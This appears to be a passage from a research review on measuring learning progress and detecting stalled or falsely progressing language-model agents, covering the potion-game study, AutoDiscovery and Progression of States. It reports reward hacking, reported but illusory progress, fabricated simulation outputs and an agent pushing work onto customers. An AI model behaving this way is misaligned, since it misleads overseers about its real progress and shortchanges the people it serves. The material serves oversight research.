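Learners can also make progress that their success rate doesn't show. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues studied this in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, in which 175 students played a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions, added two or four ingredients in order, and saw whether the recipe worked. A potion that takes two of four ingredients has 12 possible recipes. After five different recipes fail, seven remain, so the player is closer to the answer even though their success rate and ordinary learning progress are both still zero.

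The researchers called this latent learning progress and measured it by the share of recipes still untested. A model that combined it with success best described about 63% of the students, and a version that also accounted for links between recipes best described another 22%. The model with ordinary learning progress best described 12%, though it may have done poorly partly because its formula relied on changes between consecutive attempts.

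Measuring latent progress would help an overseer recognize an agent that is gradually ruling out possibilities, but it requires a known list of those possibilities, which open research rarely has.

### Language models in the potion game

For the 2026 comparison, Molinaro and colleagues turned the potion game into text and had five language models play it 50 times each. Four were general models, and the fifth, Centaur, had been trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people. The models could see the full history of their attempts. A surprise test on all six potions followed the free choices. The table compares the models' average results with those of the same 175 students. The last column gives the entropy of the choices, which is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

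| Player | Correct during free choice | Correct on the test | Repeated the previous potion | Entropy of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly. Its median test score was one sixth, which is what a player who knew one of the six recipes would get. Molinaro and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, since the model collected successes instead of learning. That seems a little harsh, because the instructions described a game of making potions and didn't ask anyone to learn all the recipes. However, most of the students tried to learn them all without being asked.

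The models also varied less than people in some respects. In all 50 of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first potion on the list most often. Gemini's test scores had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 32 for the students. However, Qwen's success rate during free choice varied more between runs than the students' did. Still, runs of every model differed more from the most similar student than students did from one another.

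Asking models to reason before answering raised their scores but didn't consistently broaden their choices. GPT-5 succeeded on 99% of its free choices and repeated the previous potion 98% of the time, while Qwen began to switch more often. Telling the models to act like students had little effect. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the students' version through a web browser and tended to repeat the same potions and recipes whether or not they worked.

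### What this means for an agent's own choices

Molinaro and colleagues didn't fit learning-progress models to the language models' choices, so their study can't show which signal, if any, the models followed. But GPT-5 did the opposite of what a learner following learning progress would do, because there is nothing left to learn from a recipe that works every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as persistent with potions it mostly failed to make, so persistence alone doesn't show whether a model has mastered its task or is stuck.

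The study measured what models do when nobody tells them what to aim for, and an explicit instruction to learn every recipe might change their behavior considerably. Most of the models also date from 2025. Gemini explored broadly, so the problem isn't common to all language models, and an overseer can't assume that one model chooses like another. Running several copies of the same model may not help much if they all get stuck in the same way.

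For now, an agent's decision to keep working on a task is weak evidence that it is still learning from it. An overseer would do better to calculate progress from the agent's forecasts and results. Before a long run, the overseer could also give the agent a short version of the monster game, with one easy task, one hard but learnable task and one random task, and count how often the agent returns to the random task.

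## Belief change as a measure of progress in automated discovery

The monster and potion games repeat a few tasks many times, so researchers can follow a player's success rate on each one. An agent that searches a dataset for discoveries may test each hypothesis only once, which leaves no success rate to follow. An observer can still record how strongly the agent believes the hypothesis before and after the experiment. AutoDiscovery, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses the change in belief to decide what to investigate next. Its developers also count large changes as discoveries, so they measure progress by belief change.

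### How AutoDiscovery measures surprise

Most automated research systems need a person to supply the question. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) starts with only a dataset, a description of it and a budget of experiments. One language-model agent plans an analysis, another predicts its outcome, which serves as the hypothesis, and a third writes the code. Other agents interpret the output and check that the analysis followed the plan.

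To measure belief, the system asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, with settings that let the answers vary. It then shows the model the experimental results and asks *n* more times. If the model answers "true" *k*₁ times before and *k*₂ times after, the system represents its beliefs as two Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a proportion:

before: Beta(1 + *k*₁, 1 + *n* − *k*₁)

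after: Beta(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂, 1 + 2*n* − *k*₁ − *k*₂).

The mean of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With GPT-4o, *n* was 30. Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the experiment and 27 times out of 30 after. The first distribution is Beta(7, 25), with a mean of 7/32, or 0.22. The second is Beta(34, 28), with a mean of 34/62, or 0.55. The Bayesian surprise is the information gain between the two, here about 11 bits. The system records a surprise only if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5, as it does here.

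The formula pools the earlier and later answers, so the final mean is only 0.55 even though 90% of the later answers were "true". Agarwal and colleagues defend the pooling with a small test. GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. When they showed it 25 facts in favor and 25 against, its answers fell to 0.51, as if the earlier belief had no effect. Pooling these answers with the earlier ones gave 0.74. But if the facts on each side were equally strong, they would cancel under Bayes' rule and leave the belief at 0.96. The pooled figure is closer to that than 0.51 is, though still well below it.

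Pooling and the 0.5 threshold can give odd results when used together. The table shows their results for three invented cases, alongside those of a simpler rule that the developers adopted later. The simpler rule counts a surprise when the average answer shifts by at least 0.3.

| "True" answers before, of 30 | "True" answers after, of 30 | Pooled means | Crosses 0.5? | Shift in average answer | Shift of 0.3 or more? |
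|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | 0.22 → 0.55 | Yes | 0.70 | Yes |
| 14 | 17 | 0.47 → 0.52 | Yes | 0.10 | No |
| 0 | 29 | 0.03 → 0.48 | No | 0.97 | Yes |

The original rule doesn't count an almost complete reversal as a surprise, but it does count a change of three answers, which chance alone could produce. If the model's answers were coin tosses both before and after an uninformative experiment, the rule would record a surprise about 35% of the time. Real answers are seldom so evenly split, but a search rewarded for surprises could return to hypotheses where they are, as a curious agent returns to a noisy TV.

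In February 2026 Agarwal and colleagues revised the method. Yes-or-no answers had exaggerated moderate beliefs, so the model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment. The reward grows with the size of the shift instead of jumping from 0 to 1. They note that the largest possible shift depends on settings such as the number of answers sampled, so raw shifts from differently configured runs aren't comparable.

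### Searching for surprises

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To extend a branch, the model reads the chain of earlier hypotheses and results that leads to one node and proposes a follow-up. The system picks the node by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which gives each node *H* the score

(surprises in *H*'s branch) / *N*(*H*) + *C* √(2 ln *N*(parent) / *N*(*H*)).

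*N* counts visits, and *C* sets how strongly the search favors branches it has seldom visited. Suppose the parent has 100 visits. One branch has produced 15 surprises in 60 visits, and another has produced 1 surprise in 5 visits. With *C* = 1, their scores are 0.64 and 1.56, so the search chooses the second branch, even though its surprise rate is slightly lower. With *C* = 0, it would choose the first.

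Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioral science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than the other search methods they tried, and did best on 17 of the datasets. When they replaced GPT-4o with o4-mini, a reasoning model, its advantage over a greedy search (*C* = 0) disappeared. They suspect that reasoning models propose fewer duplicates, which would leave the more elaborate search less to improve.

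These counts measure the language model's surprise. To find out whether people would be surprised too, the researchers recruited online raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific field, and three of them rated each hypothesis. AutoDiscovery's surprises also surprised the raters 67% of the time. When the search instead maximized the model's statements that a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%, respectively. Measuring belief change was therefore much better at finding hypotheses that surprised people than asking the model for its opinion.

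The raters were experts in a loose sense, since the screening did not require knowledge of the dataset's subject. The median rater spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. Raters reported their beliefs about each hypothesis but did not check whether the finding was correct. In a separate check of 175 hypotheses from one dataset, members of the research team judged 98.6% of the experiments valid and 98.0% of the code faithful to the plan. This suggests that coding errors were rare on that dataset, but a faithful analysis can still find a pattern that exists only by chance.

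### Findings that earlier findings already imply

The original system compares every result with what the model believed before the run began. Suppose a survey shows that people with larger families save more, and the model's belief in this claim rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The search then tests the same claim for men, for women and for people in cities. Each time the model starts again from 0.2 and ends at 0.9, so the system records four surprises, even though anyone who had read the first result would have expected the other three.

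Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, therefore replaced the fixed prior with one that takes account of the run so far. Before each experiment, the model sees earlier hypotheses from the same run, along with how strongly the evidence supported each. A result counts as a surprise if

|belief after the experiment − belief given all earlier results| ≥ 0.3.

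If the first survey result raised the model's belief in the other three claims to 0.8, its belief in each of them would then shift by only 0.1, and only the first result would count as a surprise.

The researchers applied this to hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had generated on five datasets, in three runs of 200 hypotheses each. They compared several ways of giving the model past results.

| Earlier results shown to the model | Average surprises per 200 hypotheses |
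|---|---|
| None (fixed prior) | 85.1 |
| Extracts chosen by Mem0, a memory system | 61.6 |
| All of them | 56.9 |
| The 25 most similar to the new hypothesis | 53.3 |

Showing the 25 most similar results worked best and, in longer runs, used about an eighth as much text as showing everything. It reduced the number of surprises by about 37.5%, a share that Agarwal and colleagues call spurious. That figure is net, because the updated prior removed 53.5% of the original surprises (about 45 per run) but added new ones equal to 16% of the original number (about 14 per run). About a quarter of the surprises under the updated prior were therefore ones that the fixed prior had missed.

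Updating the prior can create a new surprise when earlier results point the wrong way. Suppose the model is unsure whether larger families also save more in the countryside and starts with a belief of 0.5. The other findings raise its belief to 0.85, but the experiment then lowers it to 0.3. The shift is 0.2 from the fixed prior and 0.55 from the updated one. Agarwal and colleagues treat such cases as a cost of the method, since reminding the model of earlier findings made its expectation worse. Those findings may be irrelevant in some cases. But an exception to an established pattern is often worth knowing about, and only a comparison with the updated prior can show that a result is an exception.

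The comparison also comes close to measuring learning progress, because the run's findings move the model's expectations toward its final judgments of the same hypotheses. The findings are therefore general enough to help predict later results, which also means that many of the later experiments were partly redundant. If surprises become rarer under an updated prior, an overseer would still have to find out whether the agent has understood the dataset or is only testing variations of earlier findings.

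A small study with human experts supports the claim of redundancy. Experts in neuroscience and social science each considered 50 hypotheses from their own field, together with the five most similar earlier findings. They changed their beliefs in about half the cases. Among the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising (44 in neuroscience and 32 in social science), they judged the earlier findings informative for 29.5% and 25%, respectively. With so few cases, the true shares could plausibly lie anywhere from 18% to 44% in neuroscience and from 13% to 42% in social science. "Informative" is also weaker than "implied", the word Agarwal and colleagues use elsewhere for the same cases, because an earlier finding can make a result more likely without making the experiment pointless.

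### Why changing the reward was not enough

One remedy was to reward the search only for surprises that remain when the prior is up to date. This changed which hypotheses the search explored but hardly changed how many lasting surprises it found.

The likely reason is that the reward has little effect on what the system tests next. It influences which node the search extends, but the system then picks at random from a list of follow-ups the model has already written for that node. Many of these are variations on earlier findings. The system also receives the reward only after it has run an experiment to test the hypothesis.

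Agarwal and colleagues changed how the system picks from the list of candidates. A filter compares the model's belief in each candidate with and without the earlier results, and drops the candidate if the difference exceeds 0.2. The system then picks the remaining candidate least similar in meaning to its 25 nearest predecessors. It also discards near-duplicates during the run, which the original system did only at the end.

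These checks catch different kinds of redundancy. After the search tests a claim in a new area, the similarity rule might choose the opposite claim, which is also far from most earlier work. The filter would drop that claim because the first result already answers it. A reworded version of an unsurprising hypothesis would pass the filter because the earlier result barely changed the model's belief, but the duplicate check would catch it.

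With a budget of 500 hypotheses, the three changes together raised the number of lasting surprises by 30.6% over the original search, or about 41 per run. The gain over the original search plus the duplicate check was 13.4%, or about 21 per run, so roughly half the improvement came from not testing the same hypothesis twice.

The gain may also look larger than it is because the same model, with the same 25 reminders, both filters the candidates and scores the results. If that model is wrong about what earlier findings imply, the error affects both the filtering and the scoring. Having a different model, or people, score the results would be a fairer test.

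The filter can also remove useful hypotheses, because it drops any hypothesis that earlier results bear on strongly, even when the experiment would have contradicted those results. In the example of rural families, earlier findings moved the belief from 0.5 to 0.85, so the filter would have removed the hypothesis and the search would have missed the exception. The rule is sensible on average, because the researchers found that larger shifts of this kind left fewer lasting surprises. However, they acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look in light of stronger or conflicting evidence.

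### Belief change and accuracy

A change in belief can be the same size whether the belief becomes more accurate or less. Suppose a model's belief in a hypothesis rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. The squared error of the belief falls from 0.64 to 0.01 if the hypothesis is true, but rises from 0.04 to 0.81 if it is false.

A false experimental result can count as a discovery. For example, an analysis program might read a column backward, so that 1 means "no" instead of "yes", and shift the model from a correct belief to a false one. With a fixed prior, the system records the mistake as a surprise but not a later correction, because the correction agrees with the prior. With an updated prior, it records both as surprises.

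A search for surprises also tends to collect false results. Suppose a model correctly judges 450 of 500 hypotheses before testing them, and each experiment has a 5% chance of giving the wrong answer. If the model accepts every result, about 48 surprises correct a mistaken belief, and about 22 replace a correct belief with a false one. About 32% of the surprises are therefore false, even though only 5% of the experiments were wrong. If the model had judged 490 hypotheses correctly, about 72% of its surprises would be false, so surprises deserve more suspicion the more a model already knows.

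The usual statistical safeguards get weaker as the number of tests grows. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) considers a system that tests two thousand hypotheses overnight. If it applies one fixed threshold to all of them, the share of its reported findings that are false can rise far above the intended level. Some methods adjust the threshold as results come in, but their guarantees fail if the software breaks one of their assumptions.

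Even a competent analysis may not settle what the data show. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave language-model agents the same hypothesis and data but let them choose how to clean the data and which statistical model to use. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human research teams in similar studies, even among methodologically sound runs. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. So if AutoDiscovery runs one analysis per hypothesis, a large shift in belief may reflect an arbitrary choice in that analysis.

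A false finding can also be hard to correct. Once it is in the record, the updated prior makes any retest look redundant, so the filter drops the retest or the duplicate check discards it. Both rules avoid unnecessary experiments when the first result is right, but they prevent the replication that would expose a wrong one.

The opposite failure occurs when an agent keeps its beliefs even though the evidence should change them. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence behind the answers that a benchmark marks as correct. Claude agents still received 77% of the benchmark's credit, because they noticed the evidence was missing but often gave the original answer anyway. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a chemistry agent that proposed a molecule implying a signal from six hydrogen atoms, while the measurement showed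 three. The agent noted the mismatch but kept the molecule as its final answer. A run without surprises may therefore have produced plenty of evidence that the agent ignored.

### Checking beliefs against something outside the model

Some of these problems come from poor updating, which researchers can test separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of fictional protein and had models identify a protein's class from up to six experiments. Because they had specified every probability, they could calculate exactly what a model should believe after each result. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model's final probability for the right class was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal learner's. With reasoning, the best open-weight model matched the ideal learner.

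In a harder version, where the exact calculation is impossible, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the ideal when it could run code. Without code, models sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. Their stated beliefs were then based partly on invented results, so a measure of belief change would have included the effect of those results.

It is also possible to look for bad updating without knowing the right answers. A learner that updates correctly can't predict which way its next piece of evidence will push it, so its current belief should tell an observer nothing about the direction of the next change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested this by fitting

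change in belief = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × (current belief),

where *β*₁ should be zero. A positive value means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, whatever the evidence. It was positive in 51 of 54 tests of models reasoning step by step about forecasts, disputed opinions and reviews of academic papers. On the forecasting questions, setups with values further from zero also made less accurate predictions.

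In that study, He and colleagues examined how beliefs changed in models from 2025 or earlier as the models reasoned without searching for new evidence. The study's score could still help an overseer find a research agent that only grows more confident in what it already believes. It would not reveal a bug in the agent's code, because an agent can update perfectly on a false result.

To detect that, the overseer needs a measurement the agent hasn't influenced. Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) gives an example from a dataset of breast cancer mutations. The system found that patients with a mutation in the gene PIK3CA had mutations in another gene, TP53, less often than chance would predict. The model's belief rose from 0.50 to 0.82, and the cancer specialists working with the data found the pattern striking. The increase measures how much the analysis changed the model's belief, but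 testing whether the pattern is general requires data from other patients. Researchers independently verified some of the system's social-science findings before publishing them.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* observes that AutoDiscovery stores its results in the search tree without updating a model, and proposes a stricter test of learning. An agent predicts outcomes it hasn't seen, receives some observations and predicts again. If it has learned, its error should fall more than that of a control agent that didn't receive the observations.

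An overseer could check AutoDiscovery's belief changes by hiding half of a dataset from the search. The model would forecast results in the hidden half, once with the record of the run and once without it, and the overseer would score both sets of forecasts against the hidden data. A run full of chance findings would change many beliefs but not improve the forecasts. However, the split leaves less data for the search and can't expose a fault that affects both halves, such as a mislabeled column.

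## Detecting stalled language-model agents from their stated beliefs

AutoDiscovery uses changes in belief to decide what to investigate. A record of an agent's beliefs might also show that the agent has stopped making progress. Common agent software uses cruder methods to detect this. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph limits an agent to a set number of steps, 25 by default, and OpenHands checks for five fixed patterns of stagnation.

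Rules like these use only the agent's actions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Memory* that an agent repeating the same kind of query may be collecting evidence it needs, while one that keeps trying new things may get no closer to answering its question. Their system, Progression of States, is therefore based on what the agent believes and what it still has to do.

### A written record of beliefs and gaps

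The agent keeps a record of the objects that matter for its task, with their states and relations, and attaches a confidence to each inference. The record also lists epistemic gaps, which are things the agent still needs to find out, and achievement gaps, which are things it still needs to do. The agent works on one gap at a time, called the active gap. After each action, it updates the record. A checker called the Belief Sentinel, which uses the same language model, then checks it for unsupported claims and contradictions, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed.

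Luo and colleagues call it belief trapping when an agent keeps acting without meaningful progress toward its goal. To detect this, the system computes three measures, each between 0 and 1, over the last eight steps.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Gap persistence, *P* | Share of the gaps open at the start of the window that stay open throughout |
| Progress stagnation, *S* | Share of steps with no recorded progress |
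| Belief recurrence, *R* | How often the beliefs relevant to the active gap match those from one to four steps earlier, at whichever interval gives the most matches |

The health score is

*H* = 1 − max[*P* × max(*S*, *R*)],

where the outer maximum picks the worse of the two kinds of gap. Suppose the window were five steps long, every gap persisted, four of the five steps showed no progress, and no belief recurred. Then *P* = 1, *S* = 0.8 and *R* = 0, so *H* = 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. The system raises an alarm at 0.25 or below, so it would count this agent as trapped. If half the gaps of each kind had closed, *P* would be 0.5 and *H* would be 0.6.

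Multiplying by *P* protects an agent that is steadily finishing parts of its task, but not one with a single large gap, such as "why is this service slow?", because *P* stays at 1 until the agent has the answer. Many research questions have this form. For these questions, six steps without progress are enough for an alarm with the real window of eight steps.

Progress itself has two definitions. In tasks where the agent has to get something done, the Sentinel judges whether a step narrowed the active gap, supplied information needed to close it or advanced a plausible path to the goal. In diagnostic tasks, the system adds up the changes in confidence:

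*d* = ½ Σ |*c*ₜ(*x*) − *c*ₜ₋₁(*x*)|,

where *c*ₜ(*x*) is the agent's confidence in inference *x* at step *t*. The step counts as progress if *d* exceeds 0.30.

### Three kinds of stall

After an alarm, the system works out how the agent is stuck. In a static stall, the record has hardly changed since the previous step. In a cycle, the agent keeps returning to the same beliefs at regular intervals. In drift, the record changes, but the part that is relevant to the active gap doesn't.

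The system then adds two instructions to the agent's prompt. The first is to avoid the action that isn't working, break the cycle or return to the active gap, depending on the pattern. The second is to seek new evidence that distinguishes between the remaining explanations if the stuck gap is epistemic, or to make a relevant change in the world if it is an achievement gap. Both stay in the prompt until the health score rises above 0.25.

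In one case, an agent based on the model Kimi-K3 was investigating slow requests in an online shop's inventory service. It couldn't tell whether the service was waiting for its database or slowed by its own processing, and further searches of the logs didn't help. At step 22, the system diagnosed a static stall and prompted the agent to find evidence that would separate the two explanations. The next three actions achieved little, but the agent then checked processor activity, which had risen during the incident. At step 27, it correctly identified the cause as memory pressure in the inventory service. Luo and colleagues note that the processor data alone were not enough to establish this diagnosis.

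General encouragement to explore might not have worked. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose experiments from datasets with known results. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces but mostly picked candidates close to those they had already tested. Telling the models to explore changed none of the measures of exploration, but giving them a tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat.

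### What detection and recovery added

Luo and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household tasks in a text-only world, and LOCA-Bench has 525 cases of office work such as checking invoices. In RCA-100, the agent has to find the cause of each of 103 software failures, and in ClinDiag it has to diagnose 604 patients by requesting one piece of information at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for the model Qwen3.7-Plus.

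| Benchmark | Full history in prompt | Best rival method | Progression of States | Without consistency checks | Without detection and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 48.2 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 42.4 |

Progression of States also scored highest on every benchmark with the two other models, though sometimes narrowly. With GLM-5.3, it solved 97.0% of the ALFWorld tasks, while the next-best method solved 95.5%.

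Removing detection and recovery lowered the score in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.6 to 15.7 points. On RCA-100 the loss was only five to seven cases per model, which could be chance in any one comparison, but chance is unlikely to explain losses in all twelve. On ALFWorld and LOCA-Bench, the system without this component fell behind the best rival in five of six comparisons, so a written record of beliefs was not enough by itself.

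These tests show more about the recovery step than about the alarm. Luo and colleagues got worse results on all four benchmarks when they kept the alarm but replaced the tailored instructions with a generic request to recover. They didn't test how many agents would have succeeded if left undisturbed after an alarm. On RCA-100, the system detected trapping in 74% of Kimi-K3's attempts, and Kimi-K3 solved 51% of the cases, so at least a quarter of all attempts must have included an alarm and still ended in the right answer. The recovery step may have rescued these agents, or they may never have needed help, and an overseer who wants to use the alarm to halt runs would need to know which.

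With Qwen3.7-Plus on RCA-100, the system also used five times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as an agent with the full history in its prompt. Most of these tokens went to maintaining and checking the record, and leaving out detection and recovery reduced token use by only 9%.

### Ending stalled attempts during training

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar alarm during training. The agents ask questions over several turns to solve a puzzle and receive a reward only at the end. If an agent starts with good questions and then asks twenty useless ones, the failure also counts against the good questions during training.

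The agent's distance from the solution is defined as −log *b*(*s*\*), where *b*(*s*\*) is the probability it gives to the true answer. This distance is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth and grows as that probability shrinks. A belief trap is a set of beliefs that the agent never leaves and from which the distance is not expected to fall. Since nobody can read a model's beliefs directly, the method uses a substitute sign of stalling for each task and ends the attempt when that sign appears. The table shows test scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained with a standard algorithm called PPO.

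| The agent must find | The attempt ends early when | Score with ordinary training | Score with early ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden number | A guess contradicts earlier feedback | 91.6 | 94.0 |
| The story behind a strange situation | Five answers in a row are "unknown" | 28.8 | 36.9 |
| Which logic circuits are hidden | Three queries in a row rule nothing out | 61.7 | 77.8 |
| A user's taste in movies | The estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row | 42.0 | 49.0 |
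| A movie the user would like | The estimate moves away from the truth twice in a row | 24.3 | 38.0 |

Ending attempts early improved 17 of 18 results across three training algorithms and cut token use by up to 34%. Part of the benefit comes from shorter attempts alone. On the circuit task, ending attempts at random with a 10% probability per step raised the score to 69.0, giving nearly half the gain of the proper rule. At 50% per step, the score fell to 13.2.

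Zou and colleagues also give a theorem about when a long, useless ending makes the credit for good early actions negative. Its condition can't be met, because it requires the expected value of the agent's position to fall by more than 1 in total, and the proof assumes values between 0 and 1. Their measurements are more convincing. In failed attempts, early actions received less credit when the attempt ran longer, and more when the stopping rule cut it short.

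They also prove that requiring more stalled steps in a row makes false alarms exponentially rarer. The result doesn't cover missed stalls, which become more common. Suppose that when an agent is stuck, a noisy signal has an independent 70% chance of showing no progress at each step. A rule that requires eight such steps in a row detects the stall in only 6% of eight-step windows, while a rule that requires at least six of the eight detects it in 55%. Like the second rule, the health score tolerates occasional false signs of progress.

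### Reward that rises without more information

An agent can also improve its results while learning little from its surroundings. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found this in MediQ, where an agent questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. Reward rose during training, but the number of new clinical facts the agent obtained per question did not. To test how much the patient's answers mattered, they replaced every one with "Unknown".

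| Agent | Score with real answers | Score with every answer "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training raised the agent's score by 25 points when the patient revealed nothing and by less than 20 when the patient answered properly, so the agent had mainly become better at guessing from the opening description. A measure of belief consistency also rose from 78.7 to 92.8, which means the agent kept its first judgment more often.

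Zou and colleagues call this information self-locking. The agent gets no credit for a good question if it ignores the answer, and it can't learn to use answers if its questions bring in nothing useful. In support of this, when they kept the agents' questions but had a stronger method update the beliefs, the informativeness of the questions correlated much more closely with reward.

Their remedy labels each question as good or bad by whether it brought new evidence, and each belief update by whether confidence in the right answer rose. If an attempt contains three good steps and two bad ones, training adds *λ*/3 to the credit of each good step and subtracts *λ*/2 from that of each bad one, where *λ* sets the strength of the correction. The adjustments sum to zero, so they only move credit between steps of the same attempt. The method improved 27 of 28 results and raised the score on one preference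 task from 18.3 to 80.3. When the researchers deliberately reversed 10% of the labels in that task, the score was 40.0, but it was 65.0 when they reversed 20%, so results probably vary a lot between training runs.

The same thing happened in a simulation of a telephone company's customer service. Early in training, the agent earned more reward by getting customers to make repairs themselves, while it used its own tools less and less.

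An overseer could copy a research agent's run, replace the latest experimental results in the copy with "unavailable", and ask both versions for their conclusions. If the conclusions hardly differ, the agent isn't learning much from its experiments. Neither the reward nor the final score would reveal this problem.

### Wavering confidence as a noisy TV

Progression of States would probably detect an agent whose beliefs never change. On diagnostic tasks, it is worse at detecting an agent whose beliefs change too much, because its progress label counts any sufficiently large change in confidence, up or down, as progress. AutoDiscovery similarly counts any large shift in belief as a surprise.

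Suppose a research agent is deciding between two explanations and keeps rerunning a noisy experiment. Its confidence in the first explanation alternates between 0.7 and 0.3, and its confidence in the second does the opposite. Then *d* is 0.4 at every step, so every step counts as progress and *S* = 0. The recurrence measure detects this pattern because every belief matches the one two steps earlier, so *R* = 1. If the gap is still open, the health score is 0.

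Noisy confidence values rarely repeat so regularly. In another run, the agent's confidence might go 0.7, 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8. Every change is still above 0.30, but no value recurs. Luo and colleagues count a change in confidence as a change in belief even when the wording stays the same, so *R* is at or near zero, depending on how close two confidences must be to match. The health score is then close to 1, although the agent is about as unsure as when it started. This is the noisy-TV problem again, with random variation making a stalled agent look healthy. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens in practice.

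Smaller fluctuations can have the same effect when the record contains many inferences. The system doesn't require the confidences to add up to 1, so ten inferences that each shift by 0.07 give *d* = 0.35, enough to count as progress. Confidence can also change without any noise in the evidence. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) describes models whose confidence dipped and then recovered as evidence accumulated. The order of the evidence affected when the dip occurred.

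A steady rise in an agent's stated confidence is not a reliable sign of progress. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that in debates between agents, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the final answer was wrong and by 5.5 points when it was right.

In the 2025 truncation study, Zou and colleagues tested a rule on the movie-taste task that ends an attempt when the agent's estimate stops moving. This rule doesn't need the true answer, and at its best setting it scored 50.7, slightly above the 49.0 of the rule that does. But it would never end an attempt in which the estimate keeps jumping around.

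A better test compares how far beliefs moved with how much their uncertainty fell. For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure of movement is the sum of squared changes in the belief *b*, and uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). On average, a learner that updates correctly has movement equal to its fall in uncertainty. In the irregular example, movement is 1.61, while uncertainty falls from 0.21 to 0.16. Since a correct learner's expected movement can't exceed its initial uncertainty of 0.21, it would move 1.61 or more at most 13% of the time.

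Akke and colleagues applied this test to the models that chose experiments. A separate language model read those models' reasoning and estimated what they believed at each step. In every version of the prompt, beliefs moved more than uncertainty fell, and the first update moved them by far the most. The models overreacted to new data, whereas the models that He and colleagues studied, which reasoned without new evidence, tended to become entrenched.

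Noise in reading the beliefs also looks like movement. It can make a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact, so Akke and colleagues had to correct for it. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors add 0.02 to the expected squared change at every step. Over seven steps they add 0.14, two thirds of the initial uncertainty in the example. An overseer could estimate the error by asking the agent for the same belief several times with no new evidence in between.

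### From short tasks to research projects

All these tasks are far shorter than a research project. The four benchmarks for Progression of States allow between 30 and 150 actions, most of them a single command or query. The Dublin agent ran about the same number of computing jobs, but over ten weeks, so an eight-step window would have covered almost four days. Its plateau lasted several dozen hypotheses, so such a monitor could have raised many alarms while the agent was still ruling out designs.

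That would depend on how the system labeled a failed experiment. If it asked a language model to label it, as it does for tasks that require action, the model might count each failure as useful information. That could be correct, or it could be what *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) calls a progress mirage, in which the agent reports progress while its actual results don't improve.

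The benchmarks also have known answers, so researchers can check whether an agent that seemed to recover was right, which they usually can't do in open research. Beliefs may also become less reliable in longer runs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates in strategic games departed further from correct updating as the interaction went on.

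## Controlled tests of who can recognise false progress

The stall detectors in the last section often rely on a language model to judge whether a step made progress. That model mostly reads what the agent wrote, so a convincing account may persuade it of progress that didn't happen. Several groups have measured how often this happens by comparing such judgments with a result the agent couldn't influence.

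### Three ways to decide what to keep

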